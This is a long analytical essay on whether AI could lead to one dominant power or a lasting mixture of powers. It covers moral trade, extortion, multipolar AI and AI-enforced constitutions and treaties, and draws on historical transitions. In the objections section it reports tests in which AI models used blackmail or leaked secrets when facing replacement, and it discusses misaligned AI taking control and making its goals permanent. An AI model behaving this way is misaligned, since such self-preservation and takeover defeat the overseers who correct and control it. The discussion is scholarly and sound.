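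Assadi treats world government, strong coordination and strong defence as the three ways to prevent an evolutionary future, in which competition determines the outcome and nobody chooses it. If competition inevitably determines the outcome when all three are absent, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are absent. That is the product of their chances of being absent, each estimated assuming the earlier ones are absent. If each chance is 60 percent, the product is about 22 percent. To get it below 1 percent, someone would have to be nearly 80 percent sure of each safeguard. This bound doesn't measure how likely competing powers are to become alike, because a future nobody chose could have many niches and be very varied.

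Selection may also make powers behave alike while leaving their final goals different. A group that wants to fill the galaxy with temples and one that wants to fill it with forests both do best by building factories and armies first. If each later becomes safe from attack, it can then pursue its own goal. Competition would have removed groups that pursued their goals too early, but it would not have favoured forests over temples. This outcome requires each group to keep its goal through a long period when that goal doesn't affect what it does.

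### Gains from trade between value systems

Powers with different values can sometimes get more of what they want by dividing things up than by fighting. *Moral Trade*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes exchanges that both sides think make the world better, even though they disagree about what is good. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives the example of Annie, who cares about recycling, and Bob, who cares about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering.

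They apply the same idea to the distant future. Suppose one group wants a good ordinary human life close to home, and gives 90 of its 100 points to owning the Milky Way and 10 to owning all the other reachable galaxies. A second group wants as much happiness as possible, so it cares mainly about quantity and gives 1 point to the Milky Way and 99 to the rest.

| Arrangement | Points for the first group | Points for the second group |
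|---|---|---|
| A fight for everything, with even odds (average) | 50 | 50 |
| Each takes half of every galaxy | 50 | 50 |
| The first takes the Milky Way, the second takes the rest | 90 | 99 |

The first group gives up something worth 10 to it, and the second gives up something worth 1. Both do much better than they would by fighting, and two very different ways of life survive.

A small minority can gain as well. If the first group had only a 1 percent chance of winning a fight, it could expect 1 point from fighting and the second group could expect 99. If the second group instead gave it half of the Milky Way, the second group would have 99.5 points and the first would have 45.

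These gains arise because the two groups want different things. If both valued every galaxy equally, splitting the galaxies in half would give each group 50 points, which is no better on average than fighting, apart from the damage a war would do. Similar values can therefore be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both think worship is the most important thing but worship different gods. Each has more to gain from a deal with an environmentalist than from a deal with the other worshipper. One use of resources can sometimes satisfy two views. For example, people who value pleasure and people who value wisdom could build a society with plenty of both. But this seems unlikely if each group has a very exact idea of what is best.

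Some agents would rather gamble on getting everything than accept an equal split. Tomasik's example is an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent a quarter of the maximum value, while an even chance of getting all of it would give half the maximum on average.

Greater wealth could make deals easier or harder. People quickly tire of extra food and houses, so at first they have less to fight over as they get richer. After that, they may turn to goals they never tire of, such as having more galaxies than their neighbours. Two groups that both want to own the most cannot both succeed, however much there is to share.

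Moral trade is also rare today. In 2008 Ord proposed that charities on opposite sides of the gun-control or abortion debates take part of the money they spend opposing each other and give it to a cause they both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that does this. Perhaps each side thinks its own campaigns are more effective, or donors care more about showing loyalty than changing policy. AI assistants could find partners and negotiate more easily, but they wouldn't remove either of these reasons.

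The groups might not need to trade if they came to agree about what is good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that they would. People could learn the moral facts, if there are any, and still not care enough to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two utilitarians would want the same future only if they agreed on which of a vast range of possible experiences is best. These obstacles make lasting disagreement more likely, which makes both trade and conflict more important.

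### How threats and unequal power break the bargain

A group can also gain by threatening to do something the other side hates. Suppose Alice and Bob each control resources worth 50 points to them, and Bob cares about animals but Alice doesn't. Alice could spend 1 point on mistreating animals so badly that Bob's outcome is 30 points worse. If Bob believes she will do it, he is better off giving her 20 points not to. She then has 70 and he has 30. If he refuses and she goes ahead, she has 49 and he has 20.

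Both outcomes are worse for Bob than never meeting Alice, and both reward her for not caring about animals. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and so may lose most of their resources to people who do. Extortion also brings selection back into a world of bargaining, since a group that gets rich from it can expand and others may copy it. Better ways of making binding promises do not solve the problem, because they can also make threats more credible.

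Unequal power does less damage to a bargain when the two sides want different things. In the galaxy example, a group with a 1 percent chance of winning could still get 45 points. But if both sides value every galaxy equally, a group with a 5 percent chance of winning can expect only about a 5 percent share. Tomasik accepts that such compromises reflect strength rather than fairness.

A bargain can also make one side strong enough to break it later, and this same problem can lead to preventive war. Assadi points out that if two countries divide disputed resources sixty to forty, the country with the larger share could use it to demand more.

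Even where nobody uses force, a majority can vote to ban things that only a minority values. And if only a few people hold power, most value systems have nobody to bargain for them.

### Two pictures of a world with many AIs

People who expect many advanced AI systems to coexist imagine different worlds. In one, a few large systems balance one another as great powers do, with the weaker ones uniting against any that pulls ahead. This balance might last, but each system would have to keep up with the others, which would leave little room for unusual aims. The systems might also become more alike by exchanging parts of what they have learned. With billions of AI systems instead of a few, competition could be even harsher, because they could keep copying themselves until they ran short of energy.

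*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, is more hopeful. It argues that people underestimate the dangers of a single AI authority, including fixed values, stagnation, corruption and a single point of failure that would strongly attract attackers. It proposes a world of specialised AI services and personal AI assistants that look for, negotiate and help enforce mutually beneficial deals. It also suggests building computer systems from isolated parts, each with only the access it needs, so that a break-in at one part does not expose the rest. The institute offers grants of 3 to 5 million dollars a year for this kind of work.

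The proposals address some problems of a plural world better than others. Cheaper bargaining would help people who already have something to trade, but would do little for people whose labour AI had made worthless. AI assistants that can find good deals could also be used to find targets for extortion. The essay admits that a plural world could spread dangerous biological and cyber weapons to many actors, and its discussion of how likely such a world is consists mainly of open questions. Another weakness is its claim that history favours plural systems, because every concentrated government it could cite had foreign rivals.

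A commenter on the essay observes that having several leading AI systems raises both the chance that at least one has good values and the chance that at least one has bad values. If each of five systems independently has an 80 percent chance of turning out well, the chance that at least one does is 99.97 percent, and the chance that at least one turns out badly is 67 percent. Whether five systems are safer than one therefore depends on how much harm a single bad one can do while the others oppose it. The calculation assumes that the systems fail independently, which is doubtful if developers train them on similar data by similar methods.

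### Whether AI is already making culture more uniform

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues tested how similar different language models are. They collected 26,000 real requests with many possible good answers, such as requests for ideas or creative writing. In one test, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time and took 50 answers from each. Almost all of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, a larger one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver.

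Switching to a competitor's model therefore gave users less variety than they might expect from the number of companies. Overlapping training data could explain this, as could training one model on another's answers. But the request in the metaphor test included no context, and people who describe their own situation may get more varied replies. Many people would also compare time to a river if asked for a metaphor. Two models that often use the same metaphor can serve governments with opposite aims, so similar writing is only weak evidence of similar values.

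The larger worry is that models could make their users more alike. Models learn what people believe, repeat it to millions of users, and then learn again from text those users write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues (2025) simulated this loop with language models and also analysed real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The variety of ideas in the conversations dropped suddenly after new versions came out, and the drops lasted.

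The feedback loop predicts this pattern, but other causes could also produce it. A new version may attract different users or lead existing users to do different tasks. The conversations also can't show whether people became more alike in what they said and did away from the chatbot. A stronger test would give similar groups of people different models, or none, and compare their beliefs months later.

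Even a strong feedback loop doesn't necessarily make rival powers more alike. Suppose 80 percent of people in one country hold some belief and 20 percent in another do, and each new generation of models moves opinion in each country a tenth of the way toward the average in the models' training data. If both countries use the same model, trained equally on text from each, the gap falls from 60 points to 21 after ten generations. If each country has its own model, trained only on local text, the gap stays at 60. If each model also exaggerates the local majority's view, the gap widens while disagreement within each country shrinks.

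## How an outcome becomes permanent, with one power or with many

AI could remove many of the causes that ended past empires, so an outcome might last whether one power wins or several survive. History suggests that neither arrangement would last, since every past empire has fallen or changed beyond recognition. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel. Nobody can predict where the ball will go while the wheel spins, but it always settles in one slot.

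### Why past orders ended

The table lists the main causes of change, mostly from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, and what AI might do about each.

| Cause | Example | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers die | Bryan Caplan argues that succession was the main source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China | AI systems do not age, and better medicine might stop people from ageing |
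| Successors differ | Each generation of voters brings new views | Designers could choose the goals of AI systems, and perhaps of children |
| Institutions drift | Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about new technologies | A stored mind could answer new questions |
| Outsiders interfere | The Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government would have no outside rivals |
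| Supporters rebel | Armies launch coups, or refuse to stop them | Loyal AI could replace soldiers and officials |
| Technology upsets plans | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Eventually, little of importance would remain to invent |

Ending ageing may do little to make a regime permanent unless AI also removes the other reasons dictators lose power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

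MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the government, the police and the army with copies. Copying a person is a risky way to preserve a regime, though, because each copy might want power for itself. AI systems that cared only about the regime's goals would avoid this problem.

Values could also persist without a dictator. If parents could choose their children's moral views, and companies could choose those of their AI systems, each generation might pass on its opinions unchanged. MacAskill worries that this would stop moral progress, which may depend on new people who see things differently.

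MacAskill also expects upheavals to become rarer as society approaches technological maturity, the point at which nothing important remains to invent. A commenter on his Effective Altruism Forum summary of the essay argues that social change will slow because it comes largely from technological, economic and demographic change, which will slow after a period of explosive growth. But Christianity and Islam spread across continents when technology was changing slowly, so new ideas could still transform a technologically mature society.

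### One constitution, from drafting to enforcement

Suppose a world government wants a constitution that permanently requires elections every five years and bans weapons that could kill millions of people. Forethought's two papers describe how AI could enforce such a constitution, with each step depending on a different assumption.

The government first needs an agreed text. This assumes political agreement, and powerful factions may disagree about who can vote or which weapons to ban. The text doesn't have to cover every case, because the drafters could spend years discussing difficult examples with an AI, which would store far more about their intentions than any document could hold.

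Next, developers train the AI to make enforcing the constitution its goal. This assumes they have solved alignment, the problem of reliably giving an AI the goals its makers intend, which nobody has done yet. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant government would face an easier version of the problem. It would need only human-level AI, and it could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban competing systems. Small misunderstandings might also be tolerable, as long as the AI stopped every serious violation.

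The government then makes all military and police robots obey the constitution, and they stop anyone from building robots that don't. This assumes that no outside force can defeat the government and that nobody inside can secretly build a rival army. Constant surveillance would help, but it could be expensive. Renting roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, a full-time AI watcher for each of eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, several times world economic output. If the price fell a hundredfold, it would cost $7 trillion a year. The government might need much less surveillance if it only had to control dangerous weapons and unauthorised departures into space.

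To protect the AI from accidents, the government stores copies in many places and regularly compares them. Suppose each of eleven copies has a 1 percent chance of an error in the same spot. If the errors are independent, the chance that most copies are wrong at that spot is less than one in a billion. This method fails if something damages all the copies at once, or if they all started with the same flaw.

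The last step is to check later AI systems against the original. Suppose that 300 years later people can copy their own minds, and the constitution doesn't specify whether each copy gets a vote. The AI systems that run elections have kept learning since their training, and their goals may have shifted. The government starts up the original AI, explains the situation and asks what the constitution requires. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton how to interpret the US Constitution. The government can also brief several copies of the original AI in different ways and let them debate, in case one briefing was misleading.

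This assumes that the original AI can learn enough about the new world to judge it without changing its own goals. If the copies kept disagreeing, a cautious government could choose the option that seemed safest and forbid further discussion. It could even halt research in philosophy and technology to prevent new dilemmas. That would make the constitution more stable but could leave society stagnant.

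A constitution like this would make elections permanent without fixing who wins them. The same method could preserve a dictator's wishes in detail.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that AI could store goals accurately and protect a dominant institution from disruption. They are less sure about alignment and drift. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

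### Territory that nobody can take

These steps can all happen without a single ruler of the world. One country could adopt a permanent constitution while its neighbours adopt different ones. If no country can then conquer the others, the world stays divided. If A and B control 60 and 40 percent of all resources and neither can ever take anything from the other, that division is as locked in as a world where A owns everything.

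Defence dominance is one way an outcome could become permanent. MacAskill counts nuclear weapons as defence-dominant even though they are destructive, because they deter much stronger countries from attacking. A power with sufficiently advanced AI might overcome this deterrent, so he looks to space for a more permanent defence.

MacAskill thinks defenders will more likely than not have the advantage in wars between star systems. An attacker would have to send ships or weapons across many light-years, and the defender could probably see them coming. The defender could also keep moving its equipment, so the attacker would know only where it had been years earlier. A cloud of dust around the system would make fast attacks dangerous, because hitting even a grain of dust near the speed of light causes an enormous explosion. As a last resort, the defender could threaten to destroy whatever the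 attacker hoped to capture.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge reaches a similar conclusion about wars between galaxies. As the podcast host Rob Wiblin explains, lasers would arrive without warning, but the attacker would have to aim them using old information. If the galaxies were 2.5 million light-years apart, the attacker would see where a target had been 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the target would have had five million years to move. A projectile could steer toward its target, but at 90 percent of the speed of light it would give the defender up to 250,000 years of warning, and the defender would only have to nudge it off course.

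Invasion ships must also carry fuel to slow down when they arrive, and the attacker has to accelerate that fuel too, according to Millidge's essay in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). If braking takes nine tonnes of fuel for every tonne of ship, the attacker has to accelerate ten tonnes to deliver one.

The defender's advantage is much smaller over shorter distances. The nearest star to the Sun is about 4.2 light-years away, so the same projectile would give less than six months of warning. Lasers could also destroy planets and large structures around stars, because their positions are predictable. To be safe, a civilisation would have to spread out into moving habitats, which would use energy less efficiently. The argument is therefore strongest for distant galaxies and weaker for neighbouring stars, and it does not apply to rival powers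 that still share one planet.

Even perfect defences would only make ownership of territory permanent. MacAskill points out that ideas could still spread between territories that nobody can conquer. For values to become permanent too, the owners would have to preserve their own goals, perhaps with AI-enforced constitutions.

### Treaties that AI enforces

A binding treaty could preserve several powers even if one later became strong enough to defeat the rest. In the earlier example of preventive war, the follower attacks because it cannot trust the leader's promise of a permanent 25 percent share. If AI could enforce that promise, both sides would do better than in a war, and the follower would keep its share even after the leader became able to take everything.

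To make this work, both countries could build all their military and police AI to obey the treaty. Each would then inspect the other's systems, which requires methods for reading an AI's goals from its weights. *Law-Following AI 3* notes that states and companies act only through their agents. If one side cannot show that its AI agents will carry out an agreement, the other will be reluctant to sign, and the treaty might never get started.

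A legal article, *Treaty-Following AI*, proposes a milder version in which AI agents follow their government's orders unless doing so would break a particular treaty. The article suggests this could make a leading country's promise to share the benefits of AI "nearly irrevocable", with less intrusive inspections than other treaties need. But inspectors might still learn military secrets, hackers might take control of the agents, and governments or their agents might look for loopholes.

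If AI agents only refused to break a treaty themselves, a government could still build others that would break it. A permanent treaty would therefore have to cover every factory and data centre where someone could build such agents. Covering them all would get harder as the leader's economy grew, so the follower would want the inspections and enforcement in place before the gap between them became large.

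### Why the first division matters so much

In ordinary economic competition, a follower can catch up by copying the leader's technology. But if territory is easy to defend, copying does not give the follower any of the leader's land or stars. The first division of territory then lasts, except for voluntary trades and gifts. A treaty has a similar effect, because it fixes each side's share according to its bargaining power when it signs.

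MacAskill considers several ways to divide star systems. If governments sold them at auction, the richest buyers would get the most. If they chose a fairer method, any mistake in it could last forever. If the first to reach a star system could keep it, he expects that whoever is most powerful when settlement begins would benefit most.

Under that last rule, however, timing might matter more than power, because launching the ships could take relatively little energy. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If it took an hour, a power that controlled 1 percent of the Sun's output could collect enough energy in about four days. If everyone's ships travelled at the same speed, whoever launched first would reach every star first, so a lead of one week could be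 enough to claim an entire galaxy.

A small advantage in speed could outweigh a head start. Suppose A launches ships at 90 percent of the speed of light, and B launches ten years later at 99 percent. B's ships overtake A's after 99 light-years. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so A would get the nearby stars and B would get almost everything else. If the two powers agreed before either could launch to divide the stars equally, neither the head start nor the speed advantage would matter. Whether there is one owner or a lasting mixture could therefore depend on an agreement made before space settlement begins.

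### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime can become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. During that time, they find a way to stay for another 20, and during those 20, a way to stay for another 40. If this continues, they have reached what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". The name comes from the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine increased their life expectancy faster than they aged.

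The process could begin before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have started it. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on liberal ideas, some of the founders' values could last for an extremely long time. But other values have changed a great deal since the founding, when the Constitution permitted slavery.

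Leaders might start making an outcome permanent without having a long-term plan. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that AI could speed up politics and war so much that many upheavals would happen in a single year. Leaders who only wanted to survive for a normal lifetime would then need unusually stable institutions. Once they had built those, making them even more stable might take little extra effort.

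The table shows MacAskill's sequence under different assumptions. In the second column, the regime has a 90 percent chance of surviving each period, and each period is twice as long as the last. In the third, the periods also double, but the chance of failure halves each time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on. The last column shows a regime whose periods never exceed ten years.

| Total years | 90 percent each time (percent surviving) | Failure chance halves (percent surviving) | Ten-year periods, 90 percent each (percent surviving) |
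|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 70 | 73 | 83 | 48 |
| 1,270 | 48 | 81 | 0.0002 |
| 10,230 | 35 | 81 | practically 0 |
| 1.3 million | 17 | 81 | practically 0 |
| 1.3 billion | 6 | 81 | practically 0 |

With a 90 percent chance each time, the regime is certain to fall eventually, although it has a 17 percent chance of lasting more than a million years. MacAskill explains in a footnote that a regime can have any chance of lasting for ever only if its risk of ending in a given year falls faster than 1/t, where t is the number of years that have passed. At a constant 90 percent, the risk falls only in proportion to 1/t. The regime in the third column does better because it becomes more reliable as well as longer-lasting, and nearly all of its risk comes in the first 150 years.

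The same calculation applies to each member of a locked-in mixture. If ten powers each have an independent 81 percent chance of keeping their institutions for ever, the chance that all ten do is 12 percent, but at least two almost certainly will. A mixture could therefore be permanent even if some of its members changed completely.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. The variance falls by a third if events this century change the chance of the good outcome to 79 or 21 percent. It also falls by a third on average if this century has a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise leaves the odds unchanged.

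He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, but gives no calculation, so the figure is an informed guess. It also concerns how good the future will be, not how many powers will share it, so a world dictatorship and a permanent division among many countries could reduce the variance by the same amount.

### Objections to permanent lock-in

Some people who take lock-in seriously think the case for it is incomplete. On Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century, and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

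Alignment is the most obvious difficulty. *Treaty-Following AI* cites tests in which leading AI models used blackmail or leaked secrets when they faced replacement, often despite direct orders not to. A government would be reckless to give its army to systems like these. But unreliable alignment could still lead to a permanent outcome. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that if people kept building more capable AI without solving alignment, the AI systems would probably end up in control. Those systems could then make their own goals permanent.

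Leaders may also change their minds. An immortal ruler with a one in 1,000 chance each year of deciding to change the constitution has a 63 percent chance of doing so within 1,000 years. Rulers could prevent this by altering their own minds, as in MacAskill's example of a religious zealot who chooses to become incapable of doubt. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that almost nobody might want an institution they could never alter. MacAskill replies that people with power usually try to keep it, and that leaving the future open could seem irresponsible to anyone who fears that their enemies will win later. Many rulers in history have tried to eliminate opposing beliefs, as he argues, but there is less evidence that rulers would give up their own freedom to change course.

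Surprises could also end an order that seemed permanent before technology matures. For example, a new weapon might overcome defences that had worked for centuries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most worried about hacking, because one successful attack could do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one. They also think alien civilisations are the most likely threat to a society that has lasted for billions of years. But if Millidge is right about war between galaxies, a mature, widely scattered civilisation could probably survive an alien attack.

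Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence to AI, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who lose their jobs or freedoms may organise against AI, much as English textile workers organised to smash machines in 1811 and 1812. Countries with different laws and institutions will also adopt AI in different ways. Even the expectation of superintelligence could provoke a political upheaval large enough to change or stop its development. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

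Jedlička's paper does not address MacAskill's argument directly. Its mechanisms are strongest before AI can enforce a political order, because workers can strike only while employers need them, and soldiers can refuse orders only while armies depend on people. His point about regional differences suggests that separate countries might lock in different institutions, which would produce a permanent mixture. He concedes that resistance can also backfire. A government that suppresses an uprising may strengthen the existing order, which could set a society's path permanently.

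## What earlier social and technical transitions produced

No past order has proved permanent, but several earlier transitions ended with one kind of technology or institution almost everywhere. No single actor has spread that widely. The transitions differ considerably in what competed, what made the winner grow faster, how long it took, how large a share the winner ended with and what survived beside it.

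### Farming

Farming began about 11,500 years ago in the Middle East and later arose independently in several other regions. It competed with foraging and had the advantage of feeding more people on the same land, and the larger population then cleared more land. Farming spread into Europe mostly through migration, and less through foragers copying their neighbours. Ancient DNA shows that the continent's first farmers descended largely from people in what is now Turkey.

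In 1971 the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza estimated that farming crossed Europe at about one kilometre a year. It took some 2,500 years to get from Greece to Britain. The advance also stopped for long periods. Farmers had settled the plains of northern Germany by about 5300 BCE, but people in Denmark, who had excellent fishing, kept foraging for more than a thousand years after that.

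The book *Man the Hunter* (1968), edited by the anthropologists Richard Lee and Irven DeVore, gives rough figures for the decline of foraging.

| Year | World population | Foragers (percent) | Number of foragers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 10 million | 100 | 10 million |
| 1500 | 350 million | 1 | 3.5 million |
| 1960 | 3 billion | 0.001 | 30,000 |

If these figures are roughly right, farming became dominant mainly because farmers multiplied. Over the first 11,500 years the number of foragers fell by about two-thirds, while farmers and herders rose from nothing to almost 350 million. In 1500 foragers still had all of Australia and large parts of the Americas, far more than 1 percent of the world's land. Most of them lost it after that to settlers with ocean-going ships, guns and new diseases, so it was a later and different transition that ended a mixture thousands of years old.

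### One form of state, many states

The sovereign state also had competitors. In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt describes three forms of government that developed in Europe as trade revived after about AD 1000. Kings built territorial states such as France, Italian towns became city-states such as Venice, and northern trading towns joined leagues. The largest league, the Hansa, had nearly 200 members.

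Spruyt argues that the state won out over leagues and city-states because kings were better at standardising coins, weights and courts, and could make their subjects keep the treaties they signed. He doubts that kings' bigger armies, a common explanation, are enough to account for it, because the leagues and city-states were rich and could fight. The Hansa, for example, defeated Denmark in 1370. But it had no borders and nobody who could bind its towns, so foreign rulers found it a frustrating partner. Once most rulers governed a fixed territory, they preferred to deal with others who did too. Each new sovereign state therefore made statehood more useful to the next, which is a kind of increasing returns.

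The Hansa held its last general assembly in 1669, while Venice survived until Napoleon conquered it in 1797. Spruyt attributes the difference to the Italian city-states' clear borders, which let them behave like states in their dealings abroad.

The spread of the sovereign state first reduced the number of independent governments and then increased it. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. The United Nations started with 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, mainly because colonies became states.

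The colonies became nation-states, which Wimmer and Feinstein, in *The Rise of the Nation-State across the World, 1816 to 2001*, define as states that control their own foreign policy and have a written constitution founded on a nation of equal citizens. Of the 145 territories they followed from 1816, 139 had become nation-states by 2001, and absolute monarchs still ruled the other six. But the definition concerns only what a government claims, so a dictatorship counts if the dictator claims to rule in the name of the people. By 2000, more than 95 percent of independent states were nation-states, but fewer than half were democracies.

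Wimmer and Feinstein tested several explanations for the spread of nation-states. They found no sign that railways (their measure of industrialisation) or literacy made the change more likely. In their models, each nation-state founded next door in the previous five years raised a territory's yearly odds of becoming one by about 60 to 90 percent. Each one founded in the same empire raised the odds by 12 to 35 percent. An empire could lose many territories at once, and even at the lower figure, ten recent departures would triple the odds. Wars inside an empire also helped nationalists, while powerful empires could usually hold them back.

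They found no separate effect from the number of nation-states in the world as a whole, but their data could hardly have shown one, because that number rose along with everything else that changed over time. The book *Rethinking the End of Empire* puts more weight on self-interested local elites and great powers. Their choices mattered in 1991, when the Soviet government did not use its still enormous military power to keep the republics from leaving.

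Wimmer and Feinstein also used the countries of 2001 as their units, so their data leave out the failures of nationalists in places such as Kurdistan and Tibet, who never got a state. This makes the nation-state's success look more complete than it was.

The spread of the nation-state kept power divided partly because it broke up empires. The principle that every nation should govern itself can be adopted nearly everywhere without any one government becoming dominant. But the process was often violent, and Wimmer and Min argue in *From Empire to Nation-State* that such changes in the form of states are a major cause of war.

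### Britain's industrial lead

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and its lead is the closest historical parallel to a lead in AI. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, cheaper coal made iron cheaper, and both made better engines and railways possible. The table gives Britain's share of world output, from Angus Maddison's estimates, and of world manufacturing, from Paul Bairoch's.

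| | 18th century | Early 19th century | Peak | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output (percent) | 2.9 (1700) | 5.2 (1820) | 9 (1870) | 8 |
| Manufacturing (percent) | 1.9 (1750) | 9.5 (1830) | 22.9 (1880) | 13.6 |

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson cites an eightfold rise in Britain's share of world GDP. Maddison's figures show a rise that large only when measured from 1500, more than two centuries before the industrial revolution began. The share roughly tripled from 1700 to 1870, and it less than doubled from 1820 to 1870.

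A later starting date weakens Davidson's comparison of Britain with the United States, which has about 25 percent of world output today. If the United States gained on everyone else only as much as Britain did between 1700 and 1870, it would reach about 52 percent instead of 72, barely more than the rest of the world combined. Matching Britain's gain from 1820 to 1870 would take it to 38 percent. AI might produce a much bigger lead than steam did, but the argument would then depend on evidence about AI, and Britain's history would give it little support.

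Britain tried to stop its technology from spreading by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. Neither policy worked for long. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 and built spinning machines there from memory. By 1900 the United States had 24 percent of world manufacturing, compared with Britain's 18 percent.

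Countries outside this small group did much worse. China's share of world manufacturing fell from 33 percent in 1750 to 6 percent in 1900, according to Bairoch. The historian D. K. Fieldhouse estimated that Europeans controlled, or had once colonised, 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914. Industrial technology spread fast enough among the leading countries that none could dominate the others, but too slowly elsewhere for most of the world to resist them. Japan, South Korea and China caught up a good deal in the twentieth century, long after the conquests.

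### Whether industry made societies alike

In *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960), Clark Kerr, John Dunlop, Frederick Harbison and Charles Myers predicted that industrial countries would converge even if very different people had led their industrialization. They argued that a modern factory needs educated workers who can change jobs, managers at several levels and a web of rules, whether its owner is a capitalist or a communist party. They expected the state, large enterprises and professional associations to eventually share power in all these countries.

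In 1983 Kerr returned to the question and found that industrial countries had become more alike in how they produced things and how people worked than in their politics, ownership and beliefs. The collapse of Soviet communism a few years later removed the main rival economic system. China adopted markets but kept one-party rule, which fits Kerr's revised view better than his original one.

*Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), edited by the political scientists Peter Hall and David Soskice, explains why even rich market economies might stay different. German firms could afford to train workers for years because the workers tended to stay and the banks didn't demand quick returns. American firms raised money from shareholders who wanted quick returns, and they hired and fired quickly. In each country, these practices work well together. Suppose firms earn 10 with both long-term finance and long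 training, 10 with neither, and 7 with only one. Then no country gains by changing one practice at a time, and both combinations can survive competition indefinitely.

Later evidence is mixed. Hall and Soskice used patents to argue that liberal economies like the United States specialise in radical inventions and coordinated ones like Germany in gradual improvements. Mark Zachary Taylor showed in 2004 that this pattern depended heavily on including the United States. In *Trajectories of Neoliberal Transformation* (2017), Lucio Baccaro and Chris Howell found that employers in five European countries had all gained more freedom to set pay and conditions, even where the old institutions still formally existed.

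OECD figures show that the average share of workers with a collectively negotiated contract in its mostly rich member countries fell from about 45 percent in 1985 to 32 percent in 2017. In 2017 the share was still close to 90 percent in Sweden, compared with about 12 percent in the United States. Sixty years after Kerr's prediction, competition had pushed rich countries in the same direction, but large differences between them remained.

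Over much longer periods, societies do seem to have followed similar paths. Peter Turchin and colleagues (2018) used Seshat, a database of historical societies, to compare 414 societies from 30 regions over 10,000 years. They measured nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of government, writing and money. They found that a society that scored high on one usually scored high on the others, and that a single dimension accounted for about three-quarters of the variation.

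This is weaker evidence of convergence than it sounds. A single dimension would account for that much if each pair of characteristics had a correlation of about 0.74, and some characteristics, such as a society's population, its territory and the size of its capital, would rise together anyway. Jaeweon Shin and colleagues (2020) also found in the same data that societies grew to a certain size and then needed better ways to handle information before they could grow much further. Seshat also has many gaps. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that another study based on it had treated missing evidence about moralising gods as evidence that people had no such belief, and the journal retracted that study. Even where societies did develop similar institutions, they may not have had similar aims, since two empires with equally large bureaucracies can have opposite ideas about how to use them.

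### Why one railway gauge took only half the world

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a purer case of increasing returns. Trains can run from one line to the next only if both use the same gauge. Puffert's *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (2001) traces the most common gauge to a few coal lines near Newcastle. George Stephenson, who had worked there, used the same gauge plus half an inch for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. The rival team for the contract wanted rails almost ten inches further apart. Most engineers today would also prefer a somewhat broader gauge, but not strongly enough to justify rebuilding.

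Builders of other lines copied Stephenson's gauge so that their track could connect to his, and his assistants took it abroad. By 2000, 58 percent of the world's track used it. Another 13 percent used the Russian gauge, and three other gauges had 7 to 9 percent each. The sum of squared shares, which would be 1 under a monopoly, was about 0.38.

The feedback was local, so it did not produce a monopoly. A Spanish railway gains a lot by matching the gauge of the line it connects to, but nothing by matching a line in Ohio. Puffert built a model of this with 256 railways on a grid, each touching six others. Each railway has its own preferred gauge but also benefits from matching its neighbours and from belonging to a large network. After all the railways have chosen, any of them can convert to another gauge if the benefit exceeds the cost.

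| Version of the model | Runs that end with one gauge everywhere (percent) |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 79 |
| Conversion is free | 100 |
| Conversion costs half as much again | 47 |
| Railways benefit only from matching neighbours | 1 |
| The first four railways happen to choose the same gauge | 93 |

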